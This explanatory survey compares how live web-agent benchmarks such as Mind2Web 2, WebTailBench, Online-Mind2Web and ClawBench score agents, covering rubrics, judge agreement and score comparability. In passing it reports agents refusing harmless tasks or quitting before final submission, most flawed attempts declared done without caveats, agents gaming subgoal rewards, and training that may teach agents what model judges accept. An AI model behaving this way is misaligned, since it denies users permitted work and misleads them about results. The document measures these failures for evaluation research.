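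An agent can make progress on a task and still score zero. On one task about clinical trials, Opus 4.6 opened seven or eight relevant pages, switched to a script to collect the data, and never filled in the document the user wanted. It scored zero on all seven rubric items. A rubric with items for finding the trials would have given it some credit, so the average score depends on how the rubric divides up the work.

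### Does checking item by item agree better with people?

People labeled the rubric items for about 120 of Opus 4.6's attempts. Jang and colleagues compared the judges' labels with the human ones using accuracy and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If two judges agree on a share *p* of cases and would agree on a share *c* by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), so 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

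| Judge | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| WebJudge, one verdict per attempt | 75.2% | 0.51 |
| Rubric judge, single items | 92.3% | 0.79 |
| Rubric judge, all items met | 92.6% | 0.85 |

WebJudge erred mostly by rejecting successful attempts. The published rates imply that it rejected about 21 attempts that people had passed and accepted about 9 that people had failed. The all-items verdict wrongly rejected about 2 and wrongly accepted about 7.

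The all-items verdict is as accurate as the verdicts on single items, even though a judge that is right on 92.3% of items would get all six right only 62% of the time if its errors were independent. A wrong verdict on one item doesn't change the all-items verdict if the agent has failed another, and the judge's errors probably cluster in the same difficult attempts.

The people in the comparison worked from the same rubric as the judge, so the results show that the judge applies a rubric much as people do, but not that the rubric covers everything the user wanted. The comparison may also have put WebJudge, which doesn't use the rubric, at a disadvantage.

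Qin and colleagues tested checklist scores against human preferences. Annotators first compared attempts at the same task without seeing any checklist. Checklist scores agreed with their preferences 73.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for a single overall grade from the same judge model. The tasks involved files and software tools, so the result supports item-by-item judging in general but is weak evidence for its use on websites.

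### Rubric trees in Mind2Web 2

Mind2Web 2, the OSU NLP Group's 2025 benchmark of 130 research tasks, arranges each task's requirements in a tree so that some failures can lower the score more than others. In a flat list, missing the budget lowers it no more than missing any other item. The judge checks whether each part of a system's written answer is right and whether the cited page supports it.

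The smallest checks, at the ends of the branches, score 0 or 1. Each higher point in the tree, called a node, gets its score from the nodes directly below it, its children, which are either critical or non-critical:

- If any critical child scores below 1, the node scores 0.
- Otherwise, the node's score is the average of its non-critical children.
- If all its children are critical and all score 1, the node scores 1.

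One task is to choose five pieces of furniture from IKEA within a budget. The budget is a critical node, and the five pieces are non-critical. Each piece has critical checks of its own, so a wardrobe that meets all but one of its requirements scores 0. If the other four pieces are right and the total is within budget, the task scores 4/5, or 0.8. If all five pieces are right but the total is over budget, it scores 0. Both answers would score 0.83 on a flat rubric with the same six items.

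Some nodes are also sequential, so a failure cancels every later check in the sequence. When a task is to find a paper and then its first author's email address, the address earns no credit if the paper is wrong.

The score at the top of the tree is the task's partial completion, and the success rate is the share of tasks that score exactly 1. In the 2025 tests, OpenAI's Deep Research averaged 0.54 and fully completed 28% of the tasks. Operator, which worked by clicking through websites, averaged 0.26 and completed 10%. On a sample of 30 tasks, people averaged 0.79 and completed 54%, losing points mostly through carelessness.

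The trees take a lot of work to create. They have an average of 50 nodes and a maximum of 603, and each task has its own judging program. Language models drafted these programs and people corrected them. The whole benchmark took at least 1,000 hours to build, or nearly eight hours per task.

The OSU NLP Group reports that the judges are 99% accurate. A human evaluator initially agreed with them on 95% of checks, disagreeing on 35 of 720. A developer of the judging programs then reviewed the disagreements and attributed 27 to mistakes by the evaluator. The true accuracy may well be close to 99%, but the figure depends on the developer's reading of the disputed cases.

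### Process and outcome in WebTailBench

WebTailBench, Microsoft's test on live websites, scores process and outcome separately because an agent may do everything right and still fail when a product has sold out. The process score measures how well the agent carried out the task in the circumstances. The outcome score is a yes-or-no verdict on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

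Rosset and colleagues, whose Universal Verifier does the scoring, calculate process as the points earned divided by the points available. WebTailBench counts 0.8 or more as a process success. They list how the two scores should respond to different situations:

| What happened | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did the task correctly | success | success |
| A CAPTCHA or sold-out item stopped the agent, and it reported this | success | failure |
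| The agent chose the wrong product or date | loses points | failure, if it affects the goal |
| The agent stopped before paying, without permission to pay | success | success |
| The agent stopped before paying, although it had permission | failure | failure |

The rows about payment concern what Rosset and colleagues call a critical point, a step, such as a purchase, that the agent shouldn't take without the user's approval. One of their example tasks is to find the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and buy it on Amazon. The user gives no address or payment details. The agent should find the product, start the purchase and then stop.

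The original WebTailBench penalized agents that stopped at the customer details page, which could reward an agent for inventing a name and address. Awadallah and colleagues corrected this in WebTailBench v1.5, which counts stopping as success when the agent lacks information it needs to finish legitimately. They also updated 270 tasks that were outdated or ambiguous.

This rule stretches the definition of outcome, because some successes are purchases that the user still has to complete. An attempt blocked by a CAPTCHA also leaves the user without the face wash, but it counts as a failure. The exception is reasonable, since otherwise the best-scoring agents might be those that make up personal details.

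| Agent | Process success | Outcome success |
|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 48.8% | 24.1% |
| Fara-1.5, 9B | 64.5% | 32.3% |
| Fara-1.5, 27B | 72.9% | 40.2% |
| o3 | 69.5% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5 | 69.2% | 45.1% |
| GPT-5.4, used to generate Fara-1.5's training data | 79.6% | 57.4% |

The two scores rank the agents differently. The largest Fara-1.5 model scores higher than GPT-5 on process but lower on outcome, and o3 matches GPT-5 on process but scores ten points lower on outcome. The 0.8 threshold may explain some of this, since an agent can earn 80% of the points and still choose the wrong item at the end. Blocked websites can't easily explain it, because they should affect all the agents.

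Fara-1.5's training may also have favored process. Awadallah and colleagues kept a training example from a live website only if the Universal Verifier gave it a process score of at least 0.8, and WebTailBench later applied the same kind of check to the model.

Awadallah and colleagues trained Fara-1.5 to ask the user for missing details or permission, but no user is present during the test. When the model asks a question, the software sends a fixed reply telling it to continue without inventing information or crossing a critical point. The other agents had no way to ask. The benchmark measures whether an agent stops in the right place, but not whether it asks a useful question.

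### Writing a fair rubric

Rosset and colleagues found that language models often add requirements that the user never stated. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and find songs by its performers on Spotify. An early rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. One attempt earned 5 of 9 points and failed. Without those three items, it earned 5 of 6, which was enough to pass.

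Some requirements apply only under certain conditions. In a task about the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight, the price item counts only if such flights exist. They did, and the agent earned 1 of 4 points for that item, for a total of 10 out of 13 (0.77), just short of a pass. Without direct flights, the item would have been dropped, and the same work on the other items would have earned 9 out of 9.

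Rosset and colleagues also try not to punish one mistake twice. In one example, an agent had to find which member of NSYNC and Backstreet Boys has the longest last name, then report that person's net worth. It chose Timberlake over Kirkpatrick and lost points for that choice, but not for looking up Timberlake's net worth, because that step was correct given the name it had. A sequential node in Mind2Web 2 would give no credit for the net worth. Rosset and colleagues' approach is better for diagnosing where an agent went wrong, while Mind2Web 2's is closer to measuring how useful the answer is to the user.

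### Why people agree less about process

Two people judged each of Fara-7B's attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks. They agreed on the outcome about 80% of the time (kappa 0.57), but on the process only 72.8% of the time (kappa 0.45). Calculating process success from each person's rubric score instead, using the 0.8 threshold, lowered agreement to 68.9% (kappa 0.36).

Judging an outcome mostly means comparing the result with the request, while judging a process also means deciding whether the agent tried hard enough, whether an obstacle was its fault, and how many points to deduct for a mistake. Small differences on these questions can reverse a verdict, since a score of 0.78 is a failure and 0.82 is a success. On average, two people's scores differed by 0.21.

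Seeing the Universal Verifier's reasoning raised agreement on outcomes to 82.5% but left agreement on process unchanged. Clearer evidence can show whether a cheaper car appeared in the results, but not how many points the agent should lose for missing it.

### Rubrics and key nodes compared

Mind2Web-Live already gave partial credit in 2024, based on key nodes that an agent had to pass to reach its goal. Odysseys' rubrics also give partial credit, but they work differently.

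| | Key nodes in Mind2Web-Live | Rubrics in Odysseys |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes them | a person who recorded the task, with two reviewers | usually a language model, with a researcher checking each item |
| Evidence | web addresses, clicked elements and typed text, checked at every step | all screenshots and actions, read after the attempt |
| Unforeseen paths | no credit for a key node that the agent bypasses | credit for any path that visibly meets the requirement |
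| Aging | rules break when addresses or layouts change | items survive redesigns but can expire with the task |

Language models make requirements easier to write, but people still have to check for missing or invented ones. Missing requirements are harder to notice, because an agent that ignores them still gets a full score.

A judge that reads screenshots can credit work that doesn't show up in a web address. But a screenshot shows only what was on screen, and the judge can misread it. Qin and colleagues let their judge abstain when the record isn't enough to decide an item, and they leave that item out of the score. They note that neither Mind2Web 2 nor Odysseys has this option.

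Rubrics are more tolerant of unexpected methods, perhaps sometimes too much so. When a website refused access, Opus 4.6 sometimes opened an archived copy in the Wayback Machine, once to find a class schedule. An archived page could satisfy a rubric item even if the schedule had since changed.

Aging affects both. One Odysseys task involves reading the predicted snowfall from a National Weather Service office's winter forecast map. A new page design wouldn't affect this task, but the map may not be available in July.

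### Successful attempts that skipped subgoals

Studies of training with subgoals offer the best evidence of how reliable lists of intermediate goals are. In *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide WebArena tasks into subgoals, then compared the subgoals an agent completed with whether it finished the task.

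Of the attempts that completed every subgoal, 79% succeeded. Only 60% of successful attempts had completed every subgoal, so requiring all subgoals for success would reject the other 40%.

For example, one request is to like all the posts by a certain user in a forum about landscape photographs. The listed subgoals begin with going to the forum and searching for the user's posts. An agent could instead open the user's profile and like the relevant posts from there, skipping both subgoals. In an earlier version of their study, Wang and colleagues attribute the missed subgoals to valid alternative paths like this one. In the later version, they add that the model checking the subgoals may also have overlooked some that the agent completed.

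These were attempts by an agent that Wang and colleagues had trained with rewards for completing subgoals. An agent without that training might skip subgoals more often.

The share of subgoals completed was still a good measure of progress. If one successful and one failed attempt were chosen at random, the successful one would have the higher share about 84% of the time, counting ties as half. This supports using partial scores alongside a separate check on the final result.

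Partial credit also helped in training, unless it was weighted too heavily. An agent trained with subgoal rewards completed 43.0% of the tasks in WebArena-Lite, compared with 35.1% for one trained by an earlier method from the same starting model. In a separate test of different weights for these rewards, the success rate was 36.4% at a moderate weight of 0.3 and about 31% at almost no weight. It fell to between 28.5% and 25.5% at weights of 0.5 to 0.8, as the agent learned to collect subgoals rather than finish the task.

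## How well do agents do on live sites, and can the scores be compared?

The best reported score on Online-Mind2Web rose from 61.3% in April 2025 to 97% a year later. Most of the rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the later scores come from different judges, often chosen by the company that built the agent. Published scores are much lower on live tests with less familiar websites, or with tasks that end in a purchase or an application.

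### Six agents in April 2025

When Xue and colleagues had people judge six agents on all 300 tasks, four of the agents completed about 30%. Three of those four did no better than the fourth, SeeAct, which dates from early 2024. Claude Computer Use 3.7 and OpenAI's Operator completed about twice as many. The table gives success rates in percent. Steel.dev's *Online Mind2Web* list breaks down five agents' scores by difficulty, and Operator's medium and hard figures can be calculated from the averages that Xue and colleagues published.

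| Agent | Easy (83 tasks) | Medium (143) | Hard (74) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 83.1 | 58.0 | 43.2 | 61.3 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 90.4 | 49.0 | 32.4 | 56.3 |
| SeeAct | 60.2 | 25.2 | 8.1 | 30.7 |
| Browser Use | 55.4 | 26.6 | 8.1 | 30.0 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 56.6 | 20.3 | 14.9 | 29.0 |
| Agent-E | 49.4 | 26.6 | 6.8 | 28.0 |

This is one of the soundest comparisons available because the same people judged every agent on the same tasks. Still, it's unclear which of the top two agents was better. Operator completed 15 more tasks than Claude Computer Use 3.7, but that gap could be chance, and Claude did better on the easy tasks. A benchmark with a larger share of easy tasks would have ranked Claude above Operator.

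Operator, Claude Computer Use 3.7 and Browser Use took nearly twice as many steps on tasks they failed as on tasks they completed, usually because they repeated actions or ran into unexpected pop-ups. Operator, which explored much more than the others, spent up to 44 minutes on a hard task.

Filters and sorting caused 57.7% of Operator's errors, and wrong turns in navigation caused 19.6%. Operator often missed or misapplied limits on numbers and dates. For example, it set the wrong years when searching for used Mercedes cars. It also overlooked features that only one website had. Its strength was checking its own work. It regularly rechecked the request and added filters it had missed, and it could use the browser's "find" command to search a long page.

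The other agents had more basic problems. They ignored parts of the request, claimed to have met conditions that they hadn't, repeated the same action, or gave up when something interrupted them. They also relied on keyword search where the site offered filters.

### Above 90% in 2026

By April 16, 2026, when Steel.dev last revised its list, four systems had reported scores of 90% or more.

| System | Score | How it was scored |
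|---|---|---|
| Browser Use Cloud | 97.0% | the company's own judge, built with Anthropic's agent software |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.8% | OpenAI's own test, raw data not public |
| Agent Browser Protocol with Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.5% | results for each task public |
| TinyFish | 90.0% | all 300 attempts public |
| Navigator, from the company Yutori | 78.7% | verdicts by people |
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | 70.9% | OpenAI's own test, raw data not public |

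The order of the top four means little. Steel.dev warns that Browser Use and OpenAI used different judges, so the four-point gap between them could come entirely from the scoring. TinyFish publishes a record of every attempt, which lets outsiders rejudge its score, but the score isn't comparable with the others until someone does that.

OpenAI reported the GPT-5.4 and Atlas figures together in March 2026, without naming the judge. A single run on 300 tasks can produce 92.7% or 93.0%, but not 92.8%, and it can't produce 70.9% either, so OpenAI must have averaged several runs or used a different number of tasks. Agent Browser Protocol's 90.53% is also impossible for a single run on 300 tasks. It would fit 258 successes in 285 tasks, for example, and in that case counting the 15 missing tasks as failures would lower the score to 86%.

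A lenient judge is unlikely to explain the whole rise since Operator. If GPT-5.4 really completed only 61.3% of the tasks, a judge that accepted every success would also have to pass 81% of the failures to produce the reported 92.8%. The highest false-positive rate that Rosset and colleagues measured on this benchmark was 60%, for WebVoyager's judge running on GPT-4o. At that rate, a reported 92.8% would correspond to a true success rate of about 82%. This calculation assumes that OpenAI didn't drop many difficult tasks, and judges may be more lenient toward stronger agents, but the improvement still looks too large to be an artifact.

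The newest scores are lower. *Introducing MolmoWeb 2* (Wiggers, 2026) presents a family of open web agents that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, released on December 2, 2026. According to *MolmoWeb 2* (Le Fil IA, 2026), a French summary of the announcement, the largest of the three models, with 27 billion parameters, scored 75.3% on Online-Mind2Web with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as the judge. The smallest, with 4 billion, scored 60.3%, about the same as Operator in 2025. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 70.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.8%.

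Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.5% in one evaluation and 65.8% in another. The two used different scaffolds and took place months apart, and a different judge may also have contributed to the gap. MolmoWeb 2, at 75.3%, looks well behind Opus 4.6 when compared with the April list, but it is almost ten points ahead in Ai2's own comparison.

Ai2's comparison is the better guide because one judge assessed both models, but it has two weaknesses. First, Opus 4.6's score of 65.8% isn't a whole number of tasks out of 300, while the other three scores are, so it may have been tested under different conditions. Second, Le Fil IA explains that MolmoWeb 2 was trained by attempting tasks on real websites and having a model judge each attempt, so it may have learned what model judges accept as well as how to complete tasks. Having people judge a sample of the attempts would show how much this matters.

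### The same model in two scaffolds

Princeton's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard tests models in two scaffolds, SeeAct and Browser Use. GPT-5 completed 42.3% of the 300 tasks with SeeAct and 32.0% with Browser Use, a gap of 31 tasks that is unlikely to be due to chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores, 38.3% and 28.3%, differ by nearly as much.

Neither scaffold, SeeAct or Browser Use, is better for every model. All five OpenAI entries did better in the cheaper of their two runs, while all four Claude entries did better in the more expensive one. For GPT-5, the cheaper scaffold was SeeAct. If the same is true for the other models, OpenAI's models do better with SeeAct and Claude models do better with Browser Use. Cost is an imperfect guide to which scaffold was used, because the leaderboard's organizers have found an error that doubled some of the costs. But the Claude runs differ in cost by a factor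 of three or more, which is too much for that error to explain.

A ranking of models therefore depends on the scaffold. GPT-5 has the highest score in the table when run with SeeAct, but its Browser Use run scores eight points below Claude Sonnet 4's best run (40.0%). Comparing models within one scaffold is not necessarily fair to the models. A developer who can choose the software would find a comparison of each model's best run more useful.

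Each of the 22 entries comes from a single run. The entries ranked second to sixth scored between 38.3% and 40.0%, a difference of five tasks, so their order is uninformative. The organizers have stopped adding models, and the newest one in the table dates from August 2025. The leaderboard is useful evidence about scaffolds but no longer shows what the best agents can do.

### People and WebJudge on the same agents

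Yutori had both human reviewers and WebJudge score its own agent, Navigator, and three competitors. The first two columns of figures come from Steel.dev's record of those results. The last column is a calculation of the score WebJudge would have given if it had failed 23% of successes and passed 9% of failures, the error rates implied by the original 2025 tests.

| Agent | People | WebJudge | WebJudge, expected |
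|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator | 78.7% | 64.7% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% | 56% |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% | 46% |

For three of the agents, WebJudge's score is 12 to 14 points below the human score, and the old error rates predict WebJudge's score to within three points. WebJudge seems consistently stricter than the human graders on these agents, and a reader could allow for that when comparing its scores with human scores.

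Claude 4.5 doesn't fit the pattern, because WebJudge scored it higher than people did, and 13 points higher than expected. People ranked it last of the four, while WebJudge ranked it second. Its failures may have looked unusually convincing in screenshots, or the reviewers may have objected to something that WebJudge doesn't check. In a separate test by Browserbase, also on Steel.dev's list, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use scored 65.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.0%, which supports people's ranking.

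So no fixed correction can convert a WebJudge score into the score human evaluators would give, and a lead of a few points under WebJudge doesn't show which agent is better. Yutori also had an interest in the outcome, although its agent, Navigator, came first under both methods.

### Retries, replaced tasks and starting pages

Scores also depend heavily on the number of attempts. Ai2's *MolmoWeb 8B*, the documentation for an earlier and smaller model, reports 35.3% on Online-Mind2Web with one attempt per task and 60.5% with the best of four. On WebVoyager, the scores are 78.2% and 94.7%. A developer could report either score, so a score is incomplete without the number of attempts.

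Retrying helps less than it would if failures were random. If every task had a 35.3% chance of success on each attempt, at least one of four attempts would succeed on about 82% of the tasks. The agent evidently fails many of the same tasks every time. Users may not get even this smaller gain, because submitting a form four times, unlike repeating a search, may cause harm.

Replaced tasks probably have a smaller effect. At the expiry rates measured for the Mind2Web family, between 25 and 60 of the 300 tasks would have become impossible between April 2025 and December 2026. If the organizers replaced 40 tasks and an agent's success rate was ten points higher on the new tasks than on the old ones, its overall score would rise by only 1.3 points.

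The starting page restricts agents less on WebVoyager than on Online-Mind2Web, which tells agents not to use Google. Akkil and colleagues point out that a WebVoyager agent doesn't have to stay on the site where it starts. If that site proves difficult, the agent can try another website or a general search, so some of its successes may be on an easier site than the task's author intended.

### Operator under fixed rules

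Akkil and colleagues' Emergence WebVoyager is the clearest attempt to measure how such choices affect a published score. On its 535 tasks, with fixed rules, Operator scored 68.6%, down from a published 87%.

Replacing easy tasks can explain only part of the drop. Akkil and colleagues estimate that about 15% of WebVoyager's tasks need little or no use of a website, such as finding the world record for the men's 100 meters. Even if Operator had solved all of these and then failed every harder task that replaced them, its score would have fallen only from 87% to 72%. The rest of the drop must come from the other rules, changes to the websites, or tasks that OpenAI left out of its own test.

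The rules made reviewers' verdicts more consistent. Two reviewers agreed on 95.9% of verdicts, compared with the 79% that Rosset and colleagues found on Online-Mind2Web. WebVoyager's original wording left more room for disagreement. If a task asks for the latest preprints on quantum computing, for example, one reviewer might accept a page of results while another expects the agent to name a paper.

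Results varied greatly by website. Operator completed every task on Apple's site but only 35% of those on Booking.com. An average over 15 sites therefore depends heavily on which sites the benchmark includes, and it would poorly predict how well an agent books hotels.

The audit also found a flaw in how Browser Use reached its 89%. An automatic judge marked each attempt as success, failure or unknown, and people then checked only the failures and unknowns, so corrections could only raise the score. If an agent completes 80% of tasks and the judge wrongly passes a quarter of the failures, the final score is 85% even if the human checks are perfect.

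Akkil and colleagues reran only Operator, so their study doesn't show how much other agents' scores would change. Another agent's score might fall by more than Operator's 18 points if its developer had allowed retries or dropped hard tasks, or by less if the developer had used strict human reviewers.

### Where browser skill is close to its ceiling

Some tests no longer separate the best models. *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, describes 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The models see only screenshots and can only click and type. A program then checks the saved file item by item and gives partial credit. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each averaged 98%.

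Most of the points the top models lost were on two tasks that involve following a drawn line. On the other 50 tasks, the four best models scored between 99.5% and 100%. Artificial Analysis tried several ways to make the tasks harder but found none that was fair and still separated these models on browser use.

These results are strong evidence about how well agents handle basic controls. Five of the seven models that Artificial Analysis examined in detail lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Most of the losses came from misreading the screen. But the test avoids much of what makes the public web difficult. The agent works on its own files in one company's software, where no site blocks it, no product sells out, and a program can verify the result exactly.

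The agents were much worse at recognizing their mistakes. Of 400 finished attempts that lost points, 349 (87%) reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. Retrying didn't reliably fix mistakes either. For four of the models, 29% to 54% of the lost points were on items the model got wrong on every attempt.

Artificial Analysis also says other public browser benchmarks are close to saturation for the leading models. That is plausible for WebVoyager, where the 27-billion-parameter MolmoWeb 2 scored 94.2% and GLM-5.3-Flash scored 95.4%, and for Online-Mind2Web under some judges. It is less plausible for Odysseys, another live test, where MolmoWeb 2 fully completed only 46.0% of the long tasks, according to Le Fil IA.

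### More websites and correct answers

WebRetriever tests breadth, with 1,550 tasks on 800 websites. Industry experts and analysts helped write its professional tasks, such as finding a company's financial reports. Dong and colleagues ran three tests. In the first, the agent has to reach the right page. The second is the same, but the agent also receives written instructions for using the site. In the third, it has to find the page and extract the correct information. The table gives the success rates from human evaluation.

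| Agent | Reach the page | With instructions | Find and extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, computer use | 37.1% | 45.2% | 21.0% |
| Claude 4.5, computer use | 28.1% | 36.3% | 16.0% |
| Browser Use | 24.0% | 31.6% | 11.0% |
| UI-TARS 1.5 | 16.5% | 24.8% | 8.0% |
| Agent-E | 11.6% | 20.4% | 9.0% |
| SeeAct | 9.2% | 17.1% | 6.0% |

Gemini's and Claude's scores for reaching the page are about half what Yutori's reviewers gave the corresponding agents on Online-Mind2Web. The tasks are harder, but the reviewers and test conditions also differed, so the size of the drop is only a rough measure of difficulty. The order of the agents is more informative, as people ranked Gemini above Claude 4.5 on both benchmarks, while WebJudge ranked Claude 4.5 higher.

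The third test required agents to reach the right page and extract the correct information. Gemini reached the right page on 43% of the 100 tasks but did both on only 21%. Claude reached it on 34% and did both on 16%. Online-Mind2Web would miss many of the extraction errors because WebJudge ignores an agent's final answer.

When Dong and colleagues added written instructions for the site to the tasks in the first test, the success rates of Gemini and Claude rose by a little over 8 points. Withholding the instructions in the second test lowered the rates by about the same amount. The agents therefore failed partly because they didn't know the particular sites, but most failures remained even with the instructions.

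All six agents are from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show how the models of late 2026 would do. WebRetriever found that WebJudge with o4-mini agreed with people on only 75.1% of the attempts, about ten points less than on WebJudge's own benchmark. A judge that also read the requests each page sent to its server agreed on 91.2%. Those requests can show which filters the agent applied, even if the screenshots don't.

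### Tasks that submit something

Most live benchmarks leave out actions that change anything. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes them. Its 153 tasks on 144 live platforms include buying things, booking appointments and applying for jobs. Some require the agent to copy details from a document the user supplies into a long form.

Agents work on the real site until the final click, when a browser extension prevents real orders and applications by recording the contents of the browser's request and blocking it. A person completed each task beforehand to identify this request. In the human test runs, the extension blocked the final request on all 153 tasks and didn't interfere with ordinary browsing. The benchmark excludes tasks that need a code sent to a phone, an identity check, or a payment that can't be safely intercepted.

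A model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then compares the agent's attempt and the captured request with the person's. The agent may take a different route but must submit equivalent details. The table gives the results at release.

| Model | Success rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | $7.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | $1.02 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | $0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | $1.55 |
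| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | $1.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | $3.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | $1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | $0.11 |

There were 68 tasks (44%) that no model completed. Some attempts failed because websites blocked agents or demanded verification, and others because agents refused harmless requests under their safety rules. Six of the eight models often reached the final confirmation but didn't submit. More browser calls didn't necessarily lead to success. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 64 calls on successful attempts and 120 on failed ones.

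The low scores therefore depend on access and caution as well as skill. An agent that stops before placing an order, perhaps to ask for confirmation, fails in ClawBench but could pass in WebTailBench. A user who had authorized the purchase would also consider this a failure, but it doesn't show that the agent couldn't place the order.

Human reviewers confirmed the top score. They passed 34.6% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's attempts and agreed with the judge on 93.5%, which matters because the judge is the same model. For GPT-5.4, the reviewers and the judge agreed on 85.0% of attempts, but only on failures. The published percentages imply that the judge passed 10 attempts, the reviewers passed 13, and the two disagreed on all 23. A judge that failed every attempt would have matched the reviewers more often. GPT-5.4's score is low whichever verdicts are right, since counting all 23 attempts as successes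 would give a success rate of only 15%.

GPT-5.4 scored 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web and 6.5% on ClawBench. It did slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Odysseys, but Claude completed five times as many ClawBench tasks. On ClawBench, GPT-5.4 averaged only 13 browser calls per task, and 85 of its 153 attempts ended because the agent quit.

This looks more like stopping early than being unable to use websites, and the scaffold may have contributed. Zhang and colleagues ran every model in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program, and caution that another scaffold could give different results. To find out how much of the gap comes from the tasks, researchers could run GPT-5.4 on both benchmarks in the same scaffold and explicitly tell it in ClawBench that the user has approved the final step.
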